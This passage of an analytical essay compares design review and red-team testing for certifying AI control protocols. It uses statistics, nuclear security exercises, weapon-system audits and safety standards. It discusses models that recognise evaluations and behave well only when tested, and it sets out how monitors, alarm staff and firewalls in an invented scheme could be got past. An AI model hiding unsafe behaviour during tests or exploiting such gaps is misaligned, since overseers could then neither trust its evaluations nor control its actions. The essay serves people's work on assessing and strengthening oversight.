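Test writers often reword a few basic prompts, so the results are not independent. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.57 percent to roughly 2 percent. Kaur warns that this correction is approximate.

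Repeated answers to the same prompt are another source of dependence. Kaur discusses a test of Anthropic's Claude 2 in which testers gave the model 328 prompts, collected five answers to each, and counted four prompts as failures. Treating the 1,640 answers as independent trials would exaggerate the size of the test, because about half the answers to one of those four prompts were bad.

### What one success proves

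A red team can disprove a safety claim with one successful attack, but it can't prove the claim, however many of its attacks fail. If a developer claims that no attack can get a forbidden action past the monitors, and a red team gets one past them twice under observation, the claim is false. Butler and Finelli describe the same asymmetry in experiments on backup programs. An experiment can show that the programs don't fail independently, but no feasible experiment can show that they do fail independently at the very low failure rates aircraft require.

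Kaur estimates the strength of a reproduced success from ε, the probability that the exercise would report it even if the system could not really fail in that way. A success can multiply the odds that the system is vulnerable by as much as 1/ε. If ε is 1 percent, the odds can rise a hundredfold, which would take a certifier from 50 percent to 99 percent sure that the system is vulnerable.

Reading a design rarely refutes a claim as conclusively as a successful attack does. If a reviewer points out that the design doesn't mention any check on uploads, the developer can reply that another component handles them. The developer can't give that reply to a recording of a forbidden upload going through. But the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case used the CrowdStrike failure to refute a claim about human oversight without running anything, and a plain contradiction in a design doesn't need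 a demonstration either.

A successful red-team attack shows that the protocol can fail, but not necessarily that it is likely to. The red team may have had passwords that a real adversary would struggle to get, or may have needed several lucky accidents. The certifier should ask what help the team had before deciding how much the success matters.

When the claim is about a failure rate, one failure can be reassuring. Kaur compares a model that fails on 1 percent of prompts with one that fails half as often, and finds that a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. On average, those models would fail about five and about three times in 520 prompts, so both results favour the safer model. The finding therefore doesn't mean that a clean record can outweigh proof that a system is breakable. If the higher failure rate is one in a thousand instead,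 a clean run still favours the safer model, but a single failure favours the other model and is the stronger evidence, at 0.63 bits against 0.38.

Once the developer repairs the fault, earlier null results no longer fully apply, because the repair may have introduced a new one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair could make a system worse by any amount, and that running the new version for a long time seems to be the only way to gain confidence in it. A certifier who plans for one red-team exercise should therefore keep some of the budget for a second.

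### When a model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that the system behaves the same way in the exercise as in real use, but AI models can often tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest release did best.

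A null result is less informative if an unsafe model can recognise a test and behave well during it. Suppose a red team has a 90 percent chance of getting an unsafe model to do harm when the model doesn't recognise the test, and a 10 percent chance with a safe model. If the unsafe model recognises half of all campaigns and behaves perfectly in those, the red team's overall chance of getting it to do harm (q₁) falls to 45 percent, and a null result provides 0.71 bits of evidence that the model is safe instead of 3.17. If the unsafe model recognises every campaign, a null result is slightly more likely from an unsafe model than from a safe one.

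Running more campaigns may add little assurance. If there is a 50 percent chance that an unsafe model will recognise every campaign as a test, it has at least a 50 percent chance of passing them all. Even a thousand null results would then at most halve the odds that the model is unsafe.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a more general version of this in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. If models can respond to signs that they are being tested, good behaviour in a finite test can't distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that does so only when it sees those signs. To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small one that followed the rules when the prompt openly mentioned an evaluation and followed them less consistently when the prompt only implied one. Santos-Grueiro built the model for this purpose, so it is not evidence about how common such behaviour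 is.

The problem can arise without any intention to deceive. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested very little in snow and then bought by someone who lives where it snows all the time. If the dangerous condition occurs in a share ε of the tests, a tester who picks cases at random needs about 3/ε of them for a 95 percent chance of meeting it at least once. This is the rule of three applied to the condition instead of the failure. A tester who knows that snow is dangerous can test for it deliberately, but nobody has a complete list of the signs a model might use to recognise a test.

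Evidence is mixed on how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, describe earlier experiments in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. They also describe a study of open models in which such changes had at most small effects on the answers. Recognition can also make behaviour worse. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it realises that nothing there has consequences. A certifier therefore can't apply one standard discount to every null result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the evaluation.

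### What a certifier can do about it

She could check whether the model mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model does this in safety tests and in ordinary use, since a higher rate in the tests suggests that they look artificial. But the report acknowledges that a model's silence is not evidence that it hasn't noticed the test. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, version 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of tests and version 4.6 identified 45.5 percent, but the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent.

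Researchers have also tried to detect from a model's internal activity whether it recognises a test. To evaluate these methods, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put a special sign in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They found that none of the three kinds of method they tried could reliably predict when the sign would appear. They consider this an easy case because the model relied on obvious cues, so a certifier shouldn't accept a negative result from such a method as proof that the model didn't recognise the test.

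Making the exercise more like real use deals with the cause of the problem. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) shows that if the probability of any set of inputs differs by at most τ between the test and real use, the failure rates also differ by at most τ. With τ at 1 percent, the 0.57 percent limit from 520 clean trials becomes 1.57 percent for real use. It is hard to show that τ is that small. By a standard inequality, a model could reach the 89 percent in Li and colleagues' study only if τ were at least 53 percent, which would make the limit useless. However, the tests and real conversations in that study involved very different tasks. A faithful copy of one company's system, running its usual work, could be much closer to real use.

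In tests of a control protocol, the red team can also take the model's place. People or another AI system choose the harmful actions and see whether the monitors stop them. The result then doesn't depend on whether the deployed model would have misbehaved during the exercise, but it does depend on the red team being at least as capable as that model.

AI monitors may still recognise an exercise, and so may the staff who answer the alarms. Staff who know that the red team is working that week will probably respond faster than usual. The certifier can keep the dates secret from them and compare their response times during the exercise with those for real alarms in other weeks.

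## Do the findings carry over to monitoring and containment schemes?

Most of the figures so far come from people looking for mistakes in small programs. A control protocol also includes written rules, staff who answer alarms and servers that someone has to configure, so the percentages probably don't carry over. The reasons behind them should carry over better, because they concern which faults each method can find.

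### An invented scheme and its possible faults

Suppose a company lets a model write and run code on its servers. A program logs everything the model does, and a monitor gives each logged action a suspicion score from 0 to 100. An action that scores 80 or more raises an alarm and is held until a person on duty has judged it. A firewall keeps the servers off the internet. According to the safety argument, the monitor flags 95 percent of harmful actions and the staff recognise 90 percent of those, so together they stop 85.5 percent of harmful actions.

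The table sorts the faults this scheme might have into four classes.

| Class of fault | Example | Who is best placed to find it |
|---|---|---|
| A threat left out, or a false assumption | The design covers stolen data but not harmful changes to code that customers later run | Readers who make their own list of threats |
| Rules that contradict each other or leave a gap | One page says an unanswered alarm stops the model after thirty minutes, and another says nobody may stop it during a product launch | Readers |
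| A deployed system that differs from its design | A server that somebody added last month isn't behind the firewall | Anyone who checks the running system |
| A measured quantity that is worse than assumed | The monitor flags 60 percent of harmful actions, not 95 percent | A red team |

### Threats left out and false assumptions

A reader can find a missing threat by listing the ways the system could cause harm and checking which of them the design covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* does this and describes two kinds of route to severe harm. A model might cause the harm directly, or it might weaken the company's safeguards, making it easier for a later model to cause harm. This needn't be deliberate, since safeguards can also weaken when staff rely too heavily on AI. A red team with two weeks to get a forbidden action past the monitor would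 not observe a decline that takes a year.

Readers miss threats too, as the students who used STRIDE did. A red team won't necessarily catch what they miss, because whoever decides what it can attack may well work from the same list of threats. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes this problem in the armed forces. GAO's auditors read reports of cybersecurity tests on weapon systems under development between 2012 and 2017. The testers generally didn't target industrial control systems, which run equipment such as a ship's engines, and none of the tests covered counterfeit parts, though an enemy could have used either.

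A red team has a clearer advantage when the designers mention a threat but dismiss it because of a false assumption. If they assume that the model can't alter its own log, a reader can ask why they believe that, but a red team can test the assumption by trying to alter the log.

Sometimes it takes both design review and red-team testing to find the whole problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one of Anthropic's safeguards and its logging did not run on certain platforms for eleven months, and that the company's February 2026 risk report had not considered those platforms. A careful reader of the risk report might have asked why it left them out, but only someone who examined the platforms could have discovered that the safeguard was off.

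### Rules that conflict or leave a gap

If one page of a protocol lets an unanswered alarm stop the model and another page forbids it, a reader can find the contradiction just by comparing the two pages. A tester who checks the system against its rules can't tell which behavior is correct, because the rules conflict. The closest evidence from the software experiments concerns interface faults, which Basili and Selby's readers found more often than their testers did.

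Some contradictions appear only when somebody does the arithmetic. Suppose the model takes 50,000 harmless actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 2 percent of them. That makes 1,000 false alarms a day, which take 50 hours to judge at three minutes each. If the rota has one person on duty at a time, the staff have at most 24 hours a day for this work and can't judge every alarm. A reader who knows the false alarm rate can work this out, and the company can estimate that rate from ordinary use without a red team.

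Reviewers also found gaps in the security plans of American nuclear power plants. In 2004, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, was reviewing new plans. Wells (2004), in *Preliminary Observations on Efforts to Improve Security at Nuclear Power Plants*, told Congress that GAO had read 12 of the 65 drafts. The drafts often left out where the guards would be, how they would get to their defensive positions and how long that would take. A plant can add the positions and routes on paper, but it has to time the guards to find out how long they take to get into position.

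Reports on mock attacks showed that guards were unsure when they could use deadly force, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003). The plans couldn't reveal this uncertainty. Likewise, a control protocol may say who can stop the model, but an exercise could show that the person on duty doesn't know she is allowed to.

### Systems that don't match their design

In September 2026, Anthropic described cybersecurity tests in which a misconfiguration gave the test environments internet access they should not have had. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the cause was a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests, neither side knew about it, and checking every path to the internet beforehand would have helped to reveal it.

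A reader can't find this kind of fault in the design, because the design is correct. Similarly, the reader of the nine websites missed vulnerabilities in ready-made code he had not read.

The weapon tests uncovered many such faults. In one system, developers had fixed only 1 of the 20 weaknesses found by an earlier assessment. Officials said they had a solution, but for some reason nobody had put it in place. Some officials who were confident in their systems could not point to any test results and instead listed the security controls they had installed. GAO's auditors replied that controls work only if they are designed and installed properly, and that testers routinely defeated badly installed ones.

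These results probably overstate what a red team would add for a certifier. Many of the weapon systems had no high-level cybersecurity requirements when their development began, so experts probably had not reviewed their designs carefully for security. A protocol that has been through a demanding design review should have fewer faults left to find.

A certifier may not need a red team to find these faults. Someone can try to open an outside connection from every server, or compare the permissions in use with those in the design. NRC inspectors on ordinary plant visits found a guard who slept on duty for more than half an hour and a door with disabled tamper alarms. If the certifier arranges such checks first, the red team will have more time for difficult faults.

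### Detection rates

The safety argument for the scheme relies on the monitor flagging 95 percent of harmful actions. A reader can ask whether that number comes from a test with the threshold set at 80, and whether the test included the kinds of harm this model could do. She can also ask whether the staff's 90 percent comes from actions the monitor had flagged or from easier examples. But if nobody has tested the monitor, she can't tell from the design whether it flags 95 percent or 60 percent.

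This limit doesn't apply to every number in a safety argument. If the firewall's rules drop all outgoing connections, a reader can deduce that it blocks 100 percent of them, provided it works as described. She can't deduce such a figure for a monitor that learned from examples, or for a tired employee. She could borrow a figure from a similar scheme, but somebody had to measure that figure, and she would have to guess how similar the schemes are. Expert judgement is a poor substitute for measurement, since even Basili and Selby's professionals overestimated how much they had found.

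A reviewer can point out that a measurement is missing, but someone still has to make it. METR (2026) ran into this limit in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report, where it wrote that several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

Ordinary logs can't provide the detection rate either, because they record what the monitor flagged but not how many harmful actions it missed. Red-team members know which of their own actions were harmful, so they can count the misses. If they try 100 harmful actions and the monitor flags 95, its true detection rate for actions of that kind is plausibly between 89 and 98 percent.

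A red team can also measure how well the monitor and the staff work together. In one weapon test, the detection software correctly identified the testers' activity, but the operators had learned to ignore its warning because it was always "red". In several other tests, the system logs recorded what the testers did, but nobody read them. If the staff in the invented scheme got so used to false alarms that they approved four out of five flagged harmful actions, the monitor and staff would stop only 19 percent of harmful actions instead of 85.5 percent, even though the monitor would still flag 95 percent.

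### Approved plans that failed a mock attack

No published study seems to have counted what review and red-teaming each found in the same control protocol. The closest case is METR's work on Anthropic's sabotage report, which included both a review and a separate red-team exercise.

Nuclear power plants have a longer record of a similar pair of checks. The NRC must approve a plant's security plan before the plant can operate. The plan must protect against an assumed threat, which specifies the largest number of attackers, their training and their weapons. Between 1991 and 2001 the NRC also evaluated plants with exercises in which mock attackers attempted sabotage. GAO read the reports of all 80 evaluations.

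| Defences during the evaluation | Evaluations | Evaluations in which the attackers won at least once |
|---|---|---|
| As specified in the approved plan | 35 | 19 (54%) |
| Stronger than the approved plan | 45 | 10 (22%) |

All of these plants had approved plans, so the NRC could learn very little from approval about whether the defences would work. The 54 percent may even be too low. The plants had up to a year's notice, and an NRC official told GAO that they had used more guards than their plans provided for in 52 of the first 55 evaluations, and that the reports did not always mention it. If the official is right, at least seven of the 35 evaluations in the top row also had extra guards.

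However, the figures don't show what an attack adds to a good review. Wells said the NRC's review of the 2004 plans was largely done on paper and was not detailed enough to determine whether the plans would protect the plants. The reviewers generally did not visit the plants or ask for the studies behind the plans. If the earlier reviews were similar, the 54 percent shows what mock attacks found after a weak review. A lost exercise also doesn't show whether the plan was bad or the guards carried out a good plan badly.

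Plants have done much better since then, but *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that about 5 to 10 percent still fail each year. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and has long criticised the NRC for weakening security, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the improvement. Even after seven rounds of exercises, an approved plan is not enough to show that a plant can defend itself.

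### No fixed list of faults

In the software experiments, researchers usually knew how many faults each program had. No such count exists for a control protocol, partly because weaknesses can combine. GAO describes how attackers chain together vulnerabilities that would each be a low or moderate risk alone.

If reviewers find 20 minor weaknesses in the invented scheme and judge each one acceptable, there are still 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, far too many for them to consider one by one. A red team only has to find one combination that works. Red-teaming is therefore more valuable than the experiments suggest, since they scored each fault separately.

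A red team's list of findings will be incomplete. Defence officials told GAO that testers with limited time look for the easiest or most effective way in and don't try to identify every vulnerability.

### No answer key

Participants in the software experiments had a specification of what each program should do, but there is often no agreement on what a model should do. If a model deletes a large file, it may be tidying up or destroying evidence, and the log entry may look the same either way.

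People who only watch the system run can miss serious failures. In one weapon test, the testers rebooted the system to imitate an attack, and the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. A red team has an advantage over ordinary testing here because it knows the purpose of each of its actions and can tell evaluators which events were attacks.

But someone still has to decide whether an attack would have worked. In the nuclear exercises, both sides generally carried rubber weapons, and in one the judges couldn't tell when someone had fired or whether anyone had been hit. A red team that uses a harmless file in place of stolen data can run into a similar problem. The exercise loses much of its value if nobody has agreed beforehand what counts as success.

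### Red teams that are weaker than the model

Nobody in the software experiments was trying to exploit the faults. The security comparisons suggest that red-teaming is more valuable when there is an adversary, because a red team tends to find the faults an attacker would find. This advantage shrinks if the red team is less capable than the model it imitates.

Suppose the monitor flags 95 percent of the harmful actions that the red team can think of, but only 50 percent of a subtler kind that only the model can think of. Red-team testing would produce a detection rate of 95 percent, but a model trying to do harm would choose the subtler kind, so the rate that matters is 50 percent. A certifier who trusts the 95 percent figure could be worse off than one who has no figure and is cautious.

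A weak red team can still provide strong evidence if it succeeds, but the certifier learns little if the team fails. In one weapon test, two people got into the system within an hour and took full control within a day. A more capable attacker could presumably have done the same.

The nuclear exercises had this problem for years. The mock attackers were off-duty guards and managers, and the guards had trained only in defence. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006), the attackers in later pilot exercises did not always use the tactics of a credible, well-trained adversary. The official in charge of the original programme told GAO that it had never tested plants against some abilities of the assumed attackers, because the plants would have lost too often and the programme might have been ended.

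The people who choose the red team may also prefer a weak one. Industry representatives objected to a single permanent attack team because they thought it would become too skilled. The industry then chose a company that also provided guards at about half of the plants. The Inspector General thought that the company had taken reasonable steps to keep its attackers and guards apart, but that nobody could guarantee complete separation. Lyman writes that in April 2026 the NRC decided to let plants run their own exercises by 2028, while the NRC only observes. A developer that red-teams its own protocol has a similar conflict of interest.

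Giving the red team extra information can partly make up for a lack of skill or time. Some weapons officials complained that testers knew more about their systems than an enemy would. The test organisations replied that real adversaries don't have the testers' limits on time and money. The red team could also use the deployed model to plan the attacks, but the exercise would then depend on the model performing at its full ability, which is difficult to verify if it can recognise a test.

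### A system that keeps changing

The programs in the experiments stayed the same while people worked on them, but a company may replace its model several times a year and adjust the monitor, the threshold and the model's tools in between. Suppose each month's changes have a 5 percent chance of introducing a serious fault, and nobody finds these faults afterwards. A scheme with no serious faults at the end of an exercise would then have a 46 percent chance of having at least one a year later.

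Red-team results probably go out of date faster than design review findings. A new model can change the detection rate immediately, while the rules about who answers alarms stay the same. But a review can go out of date too, especially if it relies on what the model can't do. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case pointed out that developers try to build some of the abilities the case relied on the model lacking, because those abilities make a product more useful.

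Change therefore makes a single red-team exercise less valuable and repeat exercises more valuable. The NRC's original programme tested each plant about once every eight years. The US Department of Energy calls for a mock attack at each of its own nuclear facilities every year, partly to keep its information up to date.

Even repeated exercises give misleading results if the defenders change the system just for them. Nuclear plants could add guards and barriers for an exercise and remove them afterwards, because these weren't part of the approved plan. According to GAO, the NRC has since limited the guards in an exercise to the number in that plan. A company that normally has one person answering alarms at night should likewise have only one on duty when the red team attacks.

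## How should a certifier combine the two?

A certifier who has both a design review and a red-team exercise has to reach one verdict. Safety engineers use the term "two-legged argument" for an argument that supports the same claim with two separate lines of evidence. They hope that if one leg is faulty, the other will still support the claim.

Regulators accepted two-legged arguments before anyone had worked out how much confidence the second leg added. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) mentions the safety case for the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. One leg drew on the quality of the design process and the other on direct evaluation of the finished software. A British defence standard, Def Stan 00-55, suggested pairing a mathematical proof with statistical testing.

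### Two legs for one claim

Bloomfield and Littlewood separate two reasons to doubt a leg. The evidence may mislead even though the leg's assumptions are true, with probability a, or the assumptions may be false, with probability p. If the certifier cautiously treats the claim as false whenever the assumptions are false, her doubt is at most

a × (1 − p) + p.

If a and p are both 10 percent, the certifier's doubt is 19 percent, so she can be 81 percent confident. More tests of the same kind reduce a but not p, so even unlimited testing would leave her with 10 percent doubt.

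If the certifier adds a second leg that is just as good, and cautiously treats two sound legs as no more convincing than one, the doubt is at most a × (1 − r) + r, where r is the probability that both sets of assumptions are false.

| Chance that both legs rest on false assumptions | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 89.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 81% |

In the bottom row, the second leg adds nothing. The formula can't give more than 90 percent, however small r is, because a single sound leg gives at most 90 percent.

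Combining legs of different kinds can raise confidence more. Suppose a proof makes the claim certain if its assumptions are true, and there is a 10 percent chance that they are false. The proof alone gives 90 percent confidence, and the testing leg above gives 81 percent. Together they give 98.1 percent if the two legs' assumptions are independent. Expert reading of a control protocol is much weaker evidence than a proof, so a certifier shouldn't expect a gain this large from adding a red team to a review.

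The certifier also shouldn't expect the assumptions to be independent. Reviewers and red teams may both rely on the developer's list of the tools a model can use. If the list leaves one out, the reviewers have analysed the wrong system and the red team has attacked the wrong copy. Bloomfield and Littlewood add that one false assumption is a sign that people don't understand the system well, which makes other false assumptions more likely. They also cite research showing that physicists were overconfident about their measurements of physical constants for more than a century, despite independent checking.

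### When good news lowers confidence

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) built a more detailed model of a proof leg and a testing leg that both support the claim that a system fails less than once in a thousand demands. The proof leg checks the program against its specification, and the testing leg relies on an oracle, the person or program that decides whether each output is correct. In one example, each leg alone leaves 12 percent doubt about the claim, and the two together leave 4.5 percent. Multiplying the two doubts, as if the legs were independent, would have given 1.4 percent.

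In another example, a successful proof lowers confidence when it is added to successful tests.

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

This happens because fewer than 1 percent of systems in this example would pass a check against a correct specification, while every system is assumed to pass a check against a wrong one. A pass therefore raises the chance that the specification is wrong from about 0.03 percent to nearly 4 percent. Here a wrong specification usually comes with a wrong oracle, so the clean test record also loses most of its value as evidence.

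Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs that would produce this result, and some of the numbers look unrealistic. But a milder version is easy to imagine. If reviewers raise no objections to a 200-page safety case, it is more likely that they skimmed it than that it is flawless.

Littlewood and Wright also looked for the reverse case, in which clean tests lower the confidence gained from a successful proof, and didn't find one. But clean tests on their own can lower confidence. In one example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence from 99.6 to 66.8 percent, because so many passes suggest that the oracle is broken. A certifier can guard against this by planting faults and checking that somebody notices them.

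### Combining two verdicts

Suppose a certifier initially thinks a control protocol is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Her reviewers pass 90 percent of safe protocols and 30 percent of unsafe ones. Her red team finds nothing in 90 percent of safe protocols and 10 percent of unsafe ones. These numbers are made up, and we assume the two checks are independent once we know whether the protocol is safe.

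Out of 100 safe and 100 unsafe schemes, 90 safe and 30 unsafe ones pass the review, so a scheme that passes has a 25 percent chance of being unsafe. The red team then finds nothing in 81 of those safe schemes and 3 of those unsafe ones, so a scheme that passes both has a 3.6 percent chance of being unsafe. The same method gives the other rows of the table.

| Reviewers | Red team | Chance that the scheme is unsafe |
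|---|---|---|
| Pass it | Finds nothing | 3.6% |
| Pass it | Succeeds | 75% |
| Reject it | Finds nothing | 44% |
| Reject it | Succeeds | 98% |

In the third row, the red team's null result almost cancels the reviewers' rejection, which brings the certifier back to nearly 50 percent. She should check why the reviewers rejected the protocol before using such a figure. If they objected that nobody answers alarms at night and the red team attacked only during the day, its null result is not evidence against their objection.

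Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the review and the red team rest on the same false assumption, in which case unsafe schemes pass both checks as often as safe ones do. The chance that the scheme is unsafe is then 27 percent after the review alone and 7.8 percent after both. The possibility of a shared false assumption has little effect on the first figure but more than doubles the second, and it accounts for about three fifths of the risk that remains after both checks.

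If each check instead had its own independent 5 percent chance of resting on a false assumption, the final risk would be 5.4 percent. With the shared assumption, even a red team that caught every unsafe scheme when the assumption was true would only lower the risk to 4.8 percent. Keeping the original red team but reducing the chance of a false shared assumption from 5 to 1 percent would lower the risk to 4.5 percent. Spending a day checking the list of tools against the running system may therefore add more assurance than improving the red team.

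### Which should come first?

If the certifier only wants a pass or fail from each check and will stop at the first fail, she should start with the check that takes less time per rejection. Suppose the review takes four weeks and the red team takes six. In the example, the reviewers reject 40 percent of all schemes and the red team defeats 50 percent, so a rejection takes an average of 10 weeks of reviewing or 12 weeks of red-teaming. The review should go first, though the difference is small. A one-day attack that defeats one scheme in twenty takes an average of 20 working days, or four weeks, per rejection, so it should come before both.

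Stronger reasons favor doing the full review before the full red-team exercise. The red team needs to know what claim it is trying to refute, and a review can settle that. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers obtain a definition of the safety property, models of the system and its surroundings, a hazard analysis, and a justification for how long the safety case will stay valid. A red team could use all of these to choose its targets.

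If a late review forces a redesign, the red team may also have to repeat its work. Repairs get more expensive as well, rising in Wagner's survey from about 1 hour of staff time after a review of the requirements to 27 once the software was in use. (The second figure leaves out two extreme cases.)

Reviewers can also check whether the red team will be able to run a useful attack. *Inspection and Test Process Integration based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (Elberzhager, Rosbach and colleagues, 2012) describes a project in which testers had to give up testing the parts of a program separately because its structure made that impractical. In a control protocol, reviewers could check that the logs would reveal a successful attack and that engineers can switch off the outer layer to expose the inner one.

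### Using the review to aim the red team

In the same project, six inspectors read 12 of the program's roughly 380 classes and found 189 defects. After the developers corrected these, two testers ran the whole program and found seven more functional defects, most of them in parts nobody had inspected. The testers could have skipped the test cases for the inspected function and some similar ones, saving 8 to 23 percent of the time spent running tests, and still found all seven.

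Elberzhager, Kremer and colleagues (2013), in *Focusing Testing by Using Inspection and Product Metrics*, compared inspected classes with each other. In one round of work on a small Java program, inspectors found 26 and 27 defects in two classes and 6 and 8 in the other two. Testers later found seven defects, all in the two classes where inspectors had found the most. In the next round, inspectors found 39 and 40 defects in two classes, and testers later found six, all in the class with 39.

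These results are compatible, and both make sense for a red team. Parts that nobody read still have all their original faults, and parts where readers found many faults may be difficult and contain more. But the evidence is weak. The 2013 article evaluated 118 rules for choosing what to test, of which 19 worked in the first round, 35 in the second and 11 in both. If the rounds had been unrelated, about six would have worked in both.

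*Integrating Inspection and Test Processes Based on Context-Specific Assumptions* (2013) suggests the riskier idea that testers might skip the inspected parts if the inspectors were very experienced. This assumes that both methods can find the same defects. A certifier should reject that assumption, because the railway signalling testers found many faults that most checkers had missed.

The certifier could let the red team choose its own targets for the first few days and only then give it the reviewers' findings and a list of what the review didn't cover. The red team would then be less likely to share the reviewers' blind spots.

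### How much to spend

In the example, 25 of every 100 schemes that pass the review are unsafe. The red team would stop 22 or 23 of these and wrongly delay 7 or 8 of the 75 safe ones. If those delays cost little, the exercise is worth paying for whenever an unsafe scheme would do more than about four and a half times as much damage as the exercise costs. Control protocols are supposed to prevent serious harm, so the damage from an unsafe one will usually be well above that threshold.

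Deciding how to divide a fixed budget between design review and red-team testing is harder. Wagner (2006), in *A Model and Sensitivity Analysis of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, proposes a model that counts, for each method, only the faults that earlier methods missed. The value of finding a fault is the expected cost of leaving it in, minus the cost of removing it. The certifier would then add up these values for each method and subtract the cost of setting it up and carrying it out.

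Wagner varied the model's inputs to see which most influenced the return from the work. The kind of document containing the faults accounted for 47 percent of the variation, the amount of effort for 12 percent, and the order of the methods for less than 1 percent. Order mattered much more in a simplified version of the model, which surprised him. He left out the damage failures cause because he had too little data, though that damage is the main concern for a control protocol.

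The result still suggests that a certifier should ask where the faults are likely to be before she divides her budget between design review and red-team testing. If the protocol is mostly written rules about who does what, more design review makes sense. If it depends on a monitor that learned from examples, she needs more testing.

Careful reading also takes longer than people tend to allow for. According to Wagner's survey, the best inspection speed is about one 300-word page per hour, so each reader would need about 60 hours for a 60-page safety case.

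### When to stop

The certifier should decide what evidence would be enough before the work starts, because it is tempting to stop as soon as the results look good. Under Bloomfield and Littlewood's rule for statistical testing, a tester needs 4,603 demands without a failure to be 99 percent confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand demands. If one demand fails, the tester needs 6,635 successes alongside it, provided nobody changes the system after the failure. Littlewood and Wright note that British nuclear regulators would not accept any failure during the test, whatever the statistics showed.

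A red team's attempts aren't independent demands, so a certifier needs a different rule for red-team testing. She could require the team to find a set share of planted weaknesses and to spend a set number of weeks on the real system. After that, more attacks of the same kind add little assurance if most of the remaining doubt is about assumptions.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) argues that a probability for the main claim would help a developer see which doubts matter most and when it has done enough work. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, offer a new method for calculating that probability. Earlier methods sometimes gave implausible answers, so it would be unwise to stop work just because the probability has passed a threshold.

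### When the red team succeeds

A successful attack should lead to both a repair and a new review of the safety argument. Bloomfield and Littlewood point out that if a test finds a type of fault that a proof was supposed to rule out, confidence in the proof drops to zero. Similarly, if a red team turns off a log that the reviewers thought nobody could alter, the certifier should ask why the reviewers believed that and what else they accepted for the same reason.

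After a change, somebody should identify which claims depended on the changed part. If the model is new, the detection rates should be measured again. If the staff rota is new, a short review and a surprise alarm at night should be enough. The certifier should also set an expiry date for her approval that applies even if nobody reports a change.

### Who should be independent of whom

A protocol's designers should not be the people who attack it, because they tend to miss the same weaknesses when testing as when designing. The reviewers should not depend on the developer for their next contract, and neither they nor the red team should be able to approve the protocol. It matters less whether the reviewers and the red team come from different organisations, as long as they work separately at first and don't get all their facts from the same person.

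Using separate teams is not always enough. Bloomfield and Littlewood list arguments in which the teams analyse exactly the same evidence. This protects against a mistake by one team, but if the evidence is wrong, both teams will be wrong.

### What existing standards require

Several established standards already ask for both reading and running, although they were written for different dangers.

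DO-178C covers software on civil aircraft and sorts it into five levels by how much harm a failure could do. At the top level, developers must meet 71 objectives, 30 of them with independence, meaning someone other than the author does the checking. People review the requirements, design and code. Testers derive tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the program those tests exercised. If some code never ran, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there, so people go back to the documents.

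IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. It has four safety levels, and its lists of recommended techniques include both inspection and testing. At the top level, a system in continuous use must have fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 300 million failure-free hours by the rule of three, so assessors have to rely heavily on how engineers designed and built the system. Assessors at the top level must come from a separate organisation.

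The Common Criteria, used for security products such as smart cards, come closest to what a control protocol needs because they assume an attacker. Evaluators look up publicly known weaknesses, study the product's documents for new ones, and then attack the product to see which ones they can exploit. They rate each attack by the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it takes. To earn the highest grade, a product must withstand attackers who have a great deal of all five. A certificate applies only to a particular version and configuration of the product.

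None of the three standards lets a good review replace running the system, or good test results replace review. A certifier could adopt DO-178C's practice of tracing tests back to documents and the Common Criteria's graded levels of attacker. But the standards don't quantify how much confidence review or testing adds, and they suit products that change much less often than an AI company's models.

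### Rules for advanced AI in December 2026

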